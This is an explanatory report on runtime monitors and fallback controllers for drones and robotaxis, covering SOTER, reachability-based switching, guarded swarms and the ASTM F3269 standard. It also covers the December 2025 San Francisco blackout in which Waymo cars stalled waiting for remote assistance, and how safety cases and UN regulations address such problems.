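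These calculations assume a steady speed, but a faulty controller might accelerate towards the boundary until the fallback takes over. If the drone can accelerate at 4 m/s², the switching distance rises to 16.7 m. To allow for this, engineers only need to know how hard the motors can accelerate the drone, not whether the controller would ever do it.

### Why a well-formed module stays safe

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) turns this reasoning into a general rule. It is a programming framework for robots in which each module contains an unverified controller, a fallback and a monitor. Engineers choose a set of safe states, a smaller set of "safer" states, and the interval Δ (delta) between the monitor's checks. A state includes speed as well as position, because a drone flying at 10 m/s towards a wall 5 m away can no longer stop in time.

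A module is well-formed if it meets these conditions:

- The monitor runs every Δ, both controllers run at least that often, and both send their commands through the same outputs.
- From any safe state, the fallback keeps the drone in safe states for as long as it is in control.
- From any safe state, the fallback eventually brings the drone to a safer state and keeps it in such states for at least Δ.
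- From any safer state, no commands whatsoever could take the drone out of the safe states within 2Δ.

At each check, the monitor switches to the fallback if any possible commands could take the drone out of the safe states within 2Δ. It hands control back to the unverified software once the drone is in a safer state.

The proof considers each check in turn. If the monitor leaves the unverified controller in charge, nothing that controller does can make the drone unsafe within the next 2Δ. The next check comes after Δ, so if the monitor switches to the fallback then, the fallback has at least Δ to start. The drone is still in a safe state when the fallback starts, and the second condition ensures that it stays in one. When the monitor hands control back, the fourth condition ensures that the drone will again stay safe for 2Δ. The same argument applies at every later check, so the drone never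 leaves the safe states. The third condition isn't needed for safety, but without it the drone might never resume its task.

The proof doesn't depend on the unverified controller's code, so the controller's maker can replace the neural network without redoing the proof, provided the new one can't issue commands outside the assumed limits. Building a fallback that meets the second condition is the difficult part, which Desai and colleagues leave to existing tools from control theory.

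### 104 hours over a simulated city

Desai and colleagues tested SOTER on a drone that patrols a city. They assumed that the obstacles never move, that the engineers know where all the obstacles are, that there is no wind, and that the drone's estimates of its position and speed are accurate. They protected the software for flight control, battery management and route planning, and they planted bugs in the route planner.

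A monitor can be as simple as the battery module's, which uses two worst-case figures: the charge needed to land from the drone's greatest height and the most charge the drone could use in 2Δ. If these are 12% and 1%, for example, the drone must start landing when its charge falls below 13%. The search-and-rescue drones used a live estimate of the probability of failure, but this monitor doesn't need one.

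On a short course, the drone took 10 seconds with only the unverified flight controller, but it could hit obstacles. It took 14 seconds with the full module, including the monitor, and 24 seconds with only the cautious fallback.

In a longer test, the drone flew about 1,505 km in 104 simulated hours. The unverified controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time. The fallbacks took over and prevented a possible failure 109 times, but the drone crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours.

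In all 34 crashes, the monitor had switched correctly, but the computer didn't run the fallback in time. The team used an ordinary operating system, which can delay a program while it does something else. These delays broke the first condition, so the crashes don't contradict the proof. Desai and colleagues expect that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when programs run, would prevent such crashes, but they didn't test one. They give no crash count for the same flights without the monitor, so the size of the improvement is unknown. They also flew the software on a real drone, a 3DR Iris, and provide videos of those flights but no separate figures.

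### Another drone in the way

A wall stays where it is, so a drone that hovers in front of it remains safe. Suppose the obstacle is a second drone of the same type, approaching head-on at 10 m/s. If both brake, each needs 14.5 m:

14.5 + 14.5 = **29 m**

If the second drone keeps flying, the first still needs 14.5 m, and takes 0.2 + 10/4 = 2.7 seconds to stop. The second covers 27 m in that time:

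14.5 + 27 = **41.5 m**

If the monitor switches to the fallback at 41.5 m, the first drone stops just before the two drones meet, and the second drone then hits it while it hovers. Switching earlier only makes the first drone hover longer before the collision.

Dodging takes less room. If the first drone can accelerate sideways at 4 m/s² and needs to move 2 m to get clear, it needs one second plus the reaction time. The drones approach each other at a combined 20 m/s, so 24 m is enough. This assumes the second drone holds its course. If it dodges towards the same side, they may still collide. Pilots of crewed aircraft avoid this with a rule that both turn right.

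With the fallback, engineers therefore don't have to analyse the unverified controller, but they still have to make assumptions about other drones. If another drone may do anything, no fallback can keep the first one safe from every starting position. Engineers need a limit on the other drone's behaviour, such as a guarantee from its maker that it will also brake at 29 m. A monitor and fallback can help the maker give this guarantee, even if nobody understands the neural network on board. Both drones still have to detect each other at that distance, and each needs a way to check that the other is covered by such a guarantee.

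The same dependence appears in proofs about cars. Nigam and Talcott used an automatic prover to test whether a monitor that runs every 0.1 seconds runs often enough for one car to follow another safely. They used the safe-distance formula that Reich and colleagues applied to trucks. The prover succeeded in under ten minutes when the leader's braking was limited to 2 m/s². With limits of 5 or 8 m/s², it hadn't finished after an hour. The engineers therefore have a proof only for gentle braking, though ten checks a second may still be enough for harder braking.

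### Predicting collisions while the vehicle moves

In SOTER's city, engineers could calculate the danger zones in advance because nothing moved. Musau and colleagues used reachability analysis to calculate them live on one-tenth-scale racing cars. Twenty times a second, the software takes the unverified controller's latest command and computes a chain of boxes that contains every position the car could reach in the next second. It does the same for the other cars, assuming they hold their speed and direction. If the car's boxes overlap a wall, an obstacle or another car's boxes, the fallback takes over.

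Large boxes cause false alarms because they include positions that the car couldn't reach. The software uses any time left within its 25-millisecond limit to repeat the calculation with smaller steps, which gives tighter boxes. It returns control only after 30 safe checks in a row, or 1.5 seconds, so that the two controllers don't keep swapping.

The team ran simulated one-minute races with different speeds, obstacles and numbers of cars. Adding up the results for each unverified controller gives these totals:

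| Unverified controller | Races with a collision, no monitor | Races with a collision, with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed path | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Neural network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Steers towards the widest gap | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

Musau and colleagues write that collisions also fell for the last two controllers, but their tables show an increase for the one that steers towards gaps. With the monitor running, all ten of its collisions happened at the lowest speed and with the smaller number of cars, where it had none without the monitor. They don't explain the increase. The fallback drives at no more than 0.3 m/s and stops near obstacles, while the other cars drive at 0.5 m/s, so they may have run into the slower car.

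The fallback was itself an unverified gap-following program, so these tests mainly evaluate the switching. In further experiments, looking more than one second ahead eliminated all the collisions, but the fallback then drove much more of the time.

The calculation was fast enough for a small onboard computer. On the car's own hardware, it overran the 25-millisecond budget in at most 0.03% of checks. With a 10-millisecond budget, it overran in up to 1.6% of checks, or about once every three seconds.

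Uncertainty was more of a problem. When the software had exact values for the car's position and mechanical properties, the neural network drove for 80% of the time. With 30% uncertainty about those properties, it drove for 45% of the time. When the car also had to estimate its position and the uncertainty reached 45%, the network drove for less than 2% of the time, so the car was almost always under the control of the fallback, which drives very slowly.

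### A guarded swarm with an independent gate

*Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to a military group of two drones and one ground robot that watches a simulated stretch of coast for intruding aircraft. One layer of software combines the sensor reports and assigns tasks. A separate safety board on each vehicle blocks any command when an obstacle is too close, the vehicle tilts too far or its battery is low. The boards are meant to be made of analog circuits, so that a software fault can't affect them, but in this test they were programs.

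The task software starts a mission only if radar and radio detection agree, a camera confirms the intruder and a person authorises a response. No mission started in any of the 60 runs where the evidence conflicted, the camera confirmation came too late or the person refused. A mission started in all 20 ordinary runs, on average 12 seconds after the first detection. For most of that time, the intruder was still flying into range of the other sensors.

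The most useful result is that the board stopped a drone with a faulty steering program only when a separate component enforced the board's decisions. At first, the program that steers each vehicle also enforced those decisions. When the researchers made that program faulty, it ignored the board, and the drone hit a building at almost 5 m/s in all ten runs. They then placed an independent gate between the program and the autopilot. With the same fault and the same board, the drone stopped about 6 m from the building in all ten runs. Ten successes in ten runs are still statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%.

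The boards ran on the same computer as the software they guarded. The experiment therefore shows that the logic works, but not that a real board would survive a failure of the whole computer. It also doesn't test a change in membership, since the three vehicles were known from the start.

### Monitors that receive wrong data

A monitor can be correct and still switch too late if its sensors are wrong, and verifying its code would not reveal the problem. Suppose the drone from the first example is flying at 12 m/s but its speed sensor reports 10. The monitor switches to the fallback 14.5 m from the boundary, but the drone now needs 20.4 m to stop, so it crosses the boundary at nearly 7 m/s.

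Engineers can add a margin for the largest error they expect. In one of Nigam and Talcott's car-following designs, the "safer" level leaves enough distance for the monitor to misjudge the danger at two checks in a row. This helps with brief errors, but a sensor that is always wrong in the same direction will use up the margin.

Borghoff and colleagues found that the monitor also depends on a working clock. When the clock stayed at zero, the board treated all its sensor data as out of date and blocked every command, so the vehicle couldn't move. When the clock froze at a plausible time, the board didn't detect that its sensors had stopped and kept using their last readings. The second fault is worse because it removes part of the vehicle's protection. They recommend giving the board an independent timer.

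### Fallbacks that get in each other's way

A fallback that is safe for one drone may be dangerous in a group. In *SOTER on ROS*, Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues (2020) describe a drone that retreats to the middle of its area when it gets too close to a wall. This works well for a single drone, but if five drones used the same fallback and a gust pushed them towards the walls, they would all head for the same spot.

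The paper's other example has two ground robots, each with monitors for collisions, battery charge and the edge of the permitted area. When both robots are heading for the same place, one waits for the other. If several monitors raise an alarm at once, the robot responds to the collision first, then the boundary, then the battery, an order the programmers set by hand. This order suits ground robots because they use little energy while they wait. A drone that hovers while it waits uses up the charge its battery module had reserved for landing, so it can crash even though each fallback is safe on its own.

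Desai and colleagues prove that modules remain safe together if they control separate outputs and each keeps its guarantee whatever the others do. They leave open the harder case, in which another module must also switch when one switches to its fallback.

In an early version of the task software, two of Borghoff and colleagues' drones collided because the software kept reassigning an intruder to whichever drone was nearest, which sent both to the same point. Their safety boards were working, but each drone had only one forward-pointing laser, and the drones approached each other from above, below and the side. The team fixed the fault by assigning each intruder only once, and concluded that a real board needs sensors that cover all directions.

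A proof that holds for any number of robots could cover such cases if the template for each robot included its fallback. Engineers would then have to model where a drone goes after the monitor takes over and how long it stays there.

### What ASTM F3269 requires

The standards organisation ASTM International has turned the Simplex idea into a standard for aircraft, F3269. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), covered only unmanned aircraft. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), may also apply to parts of crewed aircraft and to ground systems.

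The standard divides the protection into four parts:

- An input manager checks data before the other parts use them.
- A safety monitor detects misbehaviour.
- A switch changes who is in control.
- One or more recovery functions keep the aircraft safe.

A person may act as the recovery function. Manufacturers derive requirements for these parts from the standard, add them to the specification of the larger system, and then show that the system meets them.

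The protective parts must be as trustworthy as the unverified function would otherwise need to be. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, who describe a draft of the 2021 edition, if an aircraft's safety depends on a function that needs level A assurance, the strictest, then the parts that guard it need level A too. This still saves the manufacturer work because the guard is usually much simpler than the function. The manufacturer can also use off-the-shelf software for the unverified part, even without access to the source code.

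The draft also requires coverage, meaning that every condition in which the unverified function may operate must have a monitor that can detect the function's misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the manufacturer has to add it or forbid operation in that condition. Suppose the example drone's sensors have a forward range of 30 m. The drone can stop within that distance from speeds up to 14.7 m/s, so the manufacturer would have to forbid higher speeds. If the drone might also meet an identical one head-on, the limit falls to about 10 m/s, assuming both brake.

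The standard doesn't specify how to calculate these limits, and it leaves hardware and software integration to other processes. SOTER's 34 crashes were integration failures, in which the operating system didn't run a correct program on time.

### Approval, and one operator with many drones

ASTM expects F3269 to provide a way to accept complex functions that are hard to certify by traditional methods, but an aviation authority has to decide whether to accept them. Neither the standard's publication nor the fact that one of Nagarajan's co-authors works for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) counts as official acceptance.

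The FAA's *Accepted Means of Compliance; Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* is an example of formal acceptance. The agency accepts a different ASTM standard, for drones that identify themselves remotely, as one way to comply with a particular rule, and adds some conditions. A manufacturer that wants to use a monitor as evidence needs its authority to agree on what the monitor protects and what it proves.

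In Europe, the requirements for many drone flights depend on a risk assessment of the specific operation. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that a monitor can reduce the assessed risk by enforcing limits on height, speed or area. A claim that the drone will stay within these limits may be easier to justify than a claim that it will avoid all other traffic, because it doesn't depend on what that traffic does.

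Approval for one guarded drone also doesn't settle how many drones one person may fly. The FAA's 2016 rules for small drones limited a pilot to one at a time unless the agency found that flying more could be done safely and granted a waiver. Someone applying to fly thirty would have to consider what happens when the fallbacks take over. At the rate in SOTER's simulation, about one takeover per flight hour, a fleet of thirty would have about one every two minutes. The pilot could ignore most of them if the monitors handed control back automatically. But a gust or a loss of satellite signals could trigger all thirty fallbacks at once, leaving the pilot with thirty drones braking or landing in the same airspace.

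## Driverless taxis approved for stated conditions and monitored in service

Many driverless taxis may need help at the same time from the few people who assist the fleet, a problem also faced by a pilot with thirty drones in the air. The taxis also share the road with drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, who have no safety certificates and offer no guarantees about how they will behave.

Nobody can list in advance every traffic situation that a driverless taxi will meet. If ten other road users approach a junction, and each may stop, go straight, turn left or turn right, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, before counting speeds, positions or someone running a red light. Regulators therefore approve the taxis for stated conditions instead of listed configurations. The company argues that its cars are safe enough in those conditions, keeps people on call for situations the software can't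 resolve, and watches for problems as it expands.

### Where the cars may drive

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a company intends an automated vehicle to drive. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary of draft UN rules by the law firm Sidley, the ODD must describe the geographic limits, types of road and their speed limits, weather, lighting, and other traffic. A company might exclude snow or freeways until it has evidence that its cars can handle them.

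Even under the stated conditions, a driverless taxi can meet endless different situations, so the safety case has to cover kinds of situation, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. Engineers test these in simulation, on tracks and on real roads.

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves the operational design domain (ODD), and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) permits the passenger service. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) describes parts of the process in a filing to the CPUC. A new operator must submit a "30-day attestation", which the CPUC introduced so that a fleet would gain experience on Californian roads before carrying passengers. To carry passengers in the CPUC's driverless deployment programme, the operator must also submit a map of the approved ODD.

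In January 2026, the CPUC asked whether an operator should attest again after certain changes to its ODD, such as adding freeways. Waymo objected that an established operator already has the road experience. It does have experience on the streets its cars already use, but city driving is weak evidence of how well a car merges onto a freeway.

An operator can also put many more cars into the same ODD. The conditions Sidley lists describe the road around one car and do not include the size of the operator's fleet.

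When the software has low confidence in how to proceed, the car can request remote assistance. The industry's Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2023) defines this as guidance from a person elsewhere who does not directly control the vehicle. This person might confirm that a lane is closed, but the software still drives the car. If the car can't continue, it should reach a minimal risk condition, for example by parking at the roadside.

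### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that videos showed several of them stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

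Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In some cases, however, a car requests confirmation from a remote assistant and waits for the answer before proceeding. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

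The timeline below combines Waymo's filing with the city's reply, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation that caused the power cut and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
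| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual level, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The largest number of incident reports reaches the city |

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo had declined to say how many cars had stalled. Three weeks later, Waymo disclosed that its fleet had logged 1,593 "stoppage events", nearly two per car. The CPUC defines these as stops of at least 120 seconds in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, so up to 64 required someone to retrieve the car.

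Waymo warns that the total includes stops with other causes, such as congestion and erratic drivers, so the number of cars that were waiting for an answer at dark signals is unknown.

The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold, with one call lasting 53 minutes. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand, while the city had records of at least four. SFMTA thinks its counts are too low, because staff dealt with emergencies before paperwork, but it concedes that the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

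### One queue for hundreds of cars

A simple model shows how a queue can stop so many cars. The figures are illustrative. Suppose 800 cars share 20 remote assistants, who each take 30 seconds to deal with a request. Together they can answer 40 requests a minute. A waiting car sends no new requests, so once the assistants are overloaded, the queue grows until the cars still moving send only 40 a minute:

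cars waiting = 800 − 40 × T

Here T is the average number of minutes a car drives between requests. If we ignore requests that happen to arrive close together, a car waits only the 30 seconds an assistant takes to answer, as long as the assistants aren't overloaded.

| A moving car sends a request every | Cars waiting | Time to get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 32 minutes | about 12 | 30 seconds |
| 16 minutes | 160 | 4 minutes |
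| 8 minutes | 480 | 12 minutes |

From the second row to the third, each moving car sends requests twice as often, but the wait triples. Delays on real streets could be worse, because a waiting car can trap others behind it. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require answering particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

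Assessing cars one at a time can hide the risk that many get stuck at once. Suppose each car is stuck for 0.1% of the time. If the cars got stuck independently, the chance that at least ten of 829 were stuck at a given moment would be about 1 in 50 million. But if they share a queue, a single overload can stop hundreds. Assuming independence here is the same mistake as multiplying the failure probabilities of two trucks whose radars share a defect.

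The evidence largely supports this reading. Waymo says that the surge lengthened response times and that some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for answers. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Before Waymo confirmed the backlog, Smith had also considered a loss of wireless communication, or cars rejecting the assistants' advice, as possible causes.

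But the backlog can't explain everything, because the car near the substation was blocking traffic more than two hours before the surge. Waymo and the city describe harm from delay, not collisions, so the cars may well have protected their passengers while obstructing everyone else.

According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo told a city hearing that the surge had also delayed answers on a second shared service, the first responder hotline. Dispatchers had seen a similar problem in June 2025, when five calls totaling 38 minutes brought no effective response.

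Waiting in a junction may be a cautious choice for one car, but hundreds of cars doing so can close the roads. Smith wants a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. If a car pauses in a live traffic lane in a way that a human driver would not, Smith says it arguably belongs at Level 3, where a person must be ready to take over, rather than Level 4.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo added an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that staff can respond sooner. The company can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told the city that in a region-wide power cut the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026).

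In the model, cutting requests from one every 8 minutes to one every 32 minutes reduces the number of waiting cars from 480 to about 12. Without that cut, Waymo would need about 50 assistants instead of 20 to keep up.

The change also removes the confirmation checks, which Waymo added in case a car misjudged a junction where the traffic lights were out. Some human drivers don't take turns at these junctions. To justify dropping the checks, engineers would need to know how often an assistant's answer had stopped a car from crossing unsafely. The regional mark is also a new shared service, so a mistake in it could affect every car in the region.

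### Keeping a safety case up to date

A safety case might include the claim that remote assistants answer promptly. Even if that is true when the regulator approves the service, it may no longer be true two years later, when the fleet is five times as big.

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Habli and Pai, 2015) proposes linking the safety case to data from operation. Engineers identify the claims and assumptions they are least sure of, monitor data about them, analyse whether confidence in the argument has changed, and respond according to rules. For example, if traffic becomes denser than the argument assumed, software can remove the part of the argument that depends on that assumption. If confidence in a claim drops below a set level, the software can assign an engineer to inspect the evidence. The paper presents an idea and a research agenda, not a trial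 on working vehicles.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, uses a similar link. It describes what a safety case should cover but sets no road test for cars to pass. It includes safety performance indicators, each of which is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt. An ordinary statistic such as miles per collision may show that something is wrong without showing which part of the argument has failed.

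Here is an illustrative indicator for a robotaxi fleet:

- **Claim:** Remote assistants answer quickly enough to keep waiting cars from obstructing traffic, even in a power cut.
- **Indicator:** The share of confirmation requests that wait 120 seconds or more, measured over every 15-minute period.
- **Threshold:** 1%.

If more than 1% of requests wait that long, the claim fails, and so does any conclusion that depends on it, such as the conclusion that 800 cars may operate in the area. The operator then has to withdraw some cars, add assistants or change the software, and has to repair the argument before returning the fleet to full size.

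The 15-minute period matters because an average over a much longer period can hide a bad hour. Suppose the fleet sends 10,000 requests a day, or 900,000 in a 90-day quarter, and 1,000 of them wait too long during one hour. Over the quarter, that is 0.11%, far below the threshold. During that hour, the 20 assistants answer 2,400 requests, so the share is about 42%. The CPUC receives stoppage data in quarterly reports, which can help it spot trends but arrive too late to take cars off the road that night.

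Even the 15-minute indicator reacts only after cars have waited two minutes. Waymo's new alert responds to the rise in requests, so it can go off before the queue gets long. On 20 December, it would presumably have gone off around 5 pm, almost an hour before Waymo suspended the service.

As with conditional safety certificates, engineers can monitor a claim only if someone thought to write it down. The claim in this case is about the capacity of remote assistance.

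### What the UN regulation requires

The EU Machinery Regulation doesn't cover road vehicles, but new UN rules will require safety cases for automated ones. In June 2026, UN committees voted for two parallel sets of rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, which are expected to include EU members, Japan and South Korea, and that these countries recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group, including the United States and China, and each country decides whether to adopt it. Both cover systems that do all the driving within an operational design domain (ODD).

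The binding regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations sent the draft, provisionally numbered 185, to the member countries on 30 July (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of them object, it counts as adopted and takes effect six months after that, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

Manufacturers must submit a safety case to an approval authority, showing that the system is free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on the authority's review, audits and in-service monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. A proposal for the accompanying guidance would let manufacturers choose how to determine what a competent and careful driver would do, as long as they explain their method, so two companies could measure their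 cars against quite different standards of driving.

The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, meaning the procedures and responsibilities through which it controls safety from development to the end of the vehicle's life. Internal and external auditors check this system periodically.

The summaries cover software updates in less detail. Vehicles must be able to receive them, and the safety management system has to link problems in service to later updates. According to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, the rules are based on the assumption that a car doesn't learn new driving behaviour by itself on the road. Behaviour should therefore change only when the manufacturer changes something. Marking a power cut on the cars' map can alter how they drive, so the safety case has to cover such data as well as the software.

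After release, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use what they learn to improve the hazard analysis. Reportable items include a car needing remote help to get through a situation. The draft guidance does not explain this item, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* notes that the regulation mentions remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination. The regulation also restricts unreasonable disruption to traffic, which might cover a car that waits ten minutes at a dark junction.

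The regulation doesn't appear to address cooperation between vehicles from different manufacturers. It approves one manufacturer's driving system at a time, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG activities for 2026 and beyond* lists connectivity among the subjects that the first version leaves out. A truck manufacturer relying on another's braking guarantee would probably find no rule about what the guarantee must contain or who is responsible for it. The document also lists remote assistance among the existing provisions that need improvement. The experts plan at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

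None of this binds Waymo in San Francisco, and Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own regulations. The federal road safety agency has instead begun to update its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and remote assistance. It is taking comments until July 2027.

### Learning from the first accident

Monitoring may not detect a hazard until someone has been exposed to it. In San Francisco, Waymo had no alert for surges in requests until after an ambulance had arrived 40 minutes late.

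Defenders of staged deployment can reply that a small fleet in restricted conditions limits the damage. Suppose an unknown fault causes an incident once every 2 million miles on average, each car drives 100 miles a day, and engineers need ten days after the first incident to correct the fault. If the cars keep driving in the meantime:

| Cars | Average time to the first incident | Further incidents expected before the correction |
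|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 days | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 20 days | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 2 days | 5 |

The first incident happens whatever the size of the fleet, but a small fleet will probably not have a second. Restricting the conditions can also make the first incident less serious, for instance by keeping the cars on slow streets.

This is a good reply for faults that each car meets separately, such as misreading an unusual road sign, but a much weaker one for the San Francisco jam, because that hazard depended on the number of cars. In the queue model, 200 cars that each send a request every eight minutes produce at most 25 requests a minute, well within the assistants' capacity of 40 a minute. With 800 cars, more than half the fleet is waiting. Years of smooth operation with the smaller fleet would not have revealed the problem. Waymo found its checks effective in smaller power cuts.

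Waymo's fleet had driven more than 100 million driverless miles, but very few of them can have been in a blackout across a third of a city. For that hazard, the relevant evidence is the number of large power cuts the fleet has been through rather than its total mileage.

Restricting the conditions also works better for hazards that can be forecast. An operator can keep its cars at the depot when snow is expected, but a power cut can start while they are on the road. If the ODD excluded blackouts, hundreds of cars would have to find somewhere to park at once, on streets where the traffic signals are out. The city received more reports in the two hours after Waymo suspended its service than at any other time that day.

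Planners could have found this hazard before it happened. Smith notes that in late 2024 a federal advisory committee recommended emergency plans and scenario planning, and that Smith and Matt Wansley had also called for plans that consider what happens when remote assistants are overwhelmed. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, argues that regulators should control how robotaxi companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

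SFMTA asks the state to require emergency plans suited to the size of each fleet. Operators would consult local agencies about the plans and rehearse them in tabletop exercises, and also on the road if an agency asks. They would revise the plans as the fleet or its territory grows. Waymo told the CPUC that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's new rules to address, because the company had already identified improvements.

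The city has the stronger case because Waymo's improvements deal with dark traffic signals, but an earthquake could also bring down the mobile network. The cars might then be unable to receive word that the region had been marked or to contact an assistant, and dispatchers might be unable to reach the hotline. Waymo could rehearse such an outage with a simulated fleet and a few disconnected cars on a closed track.
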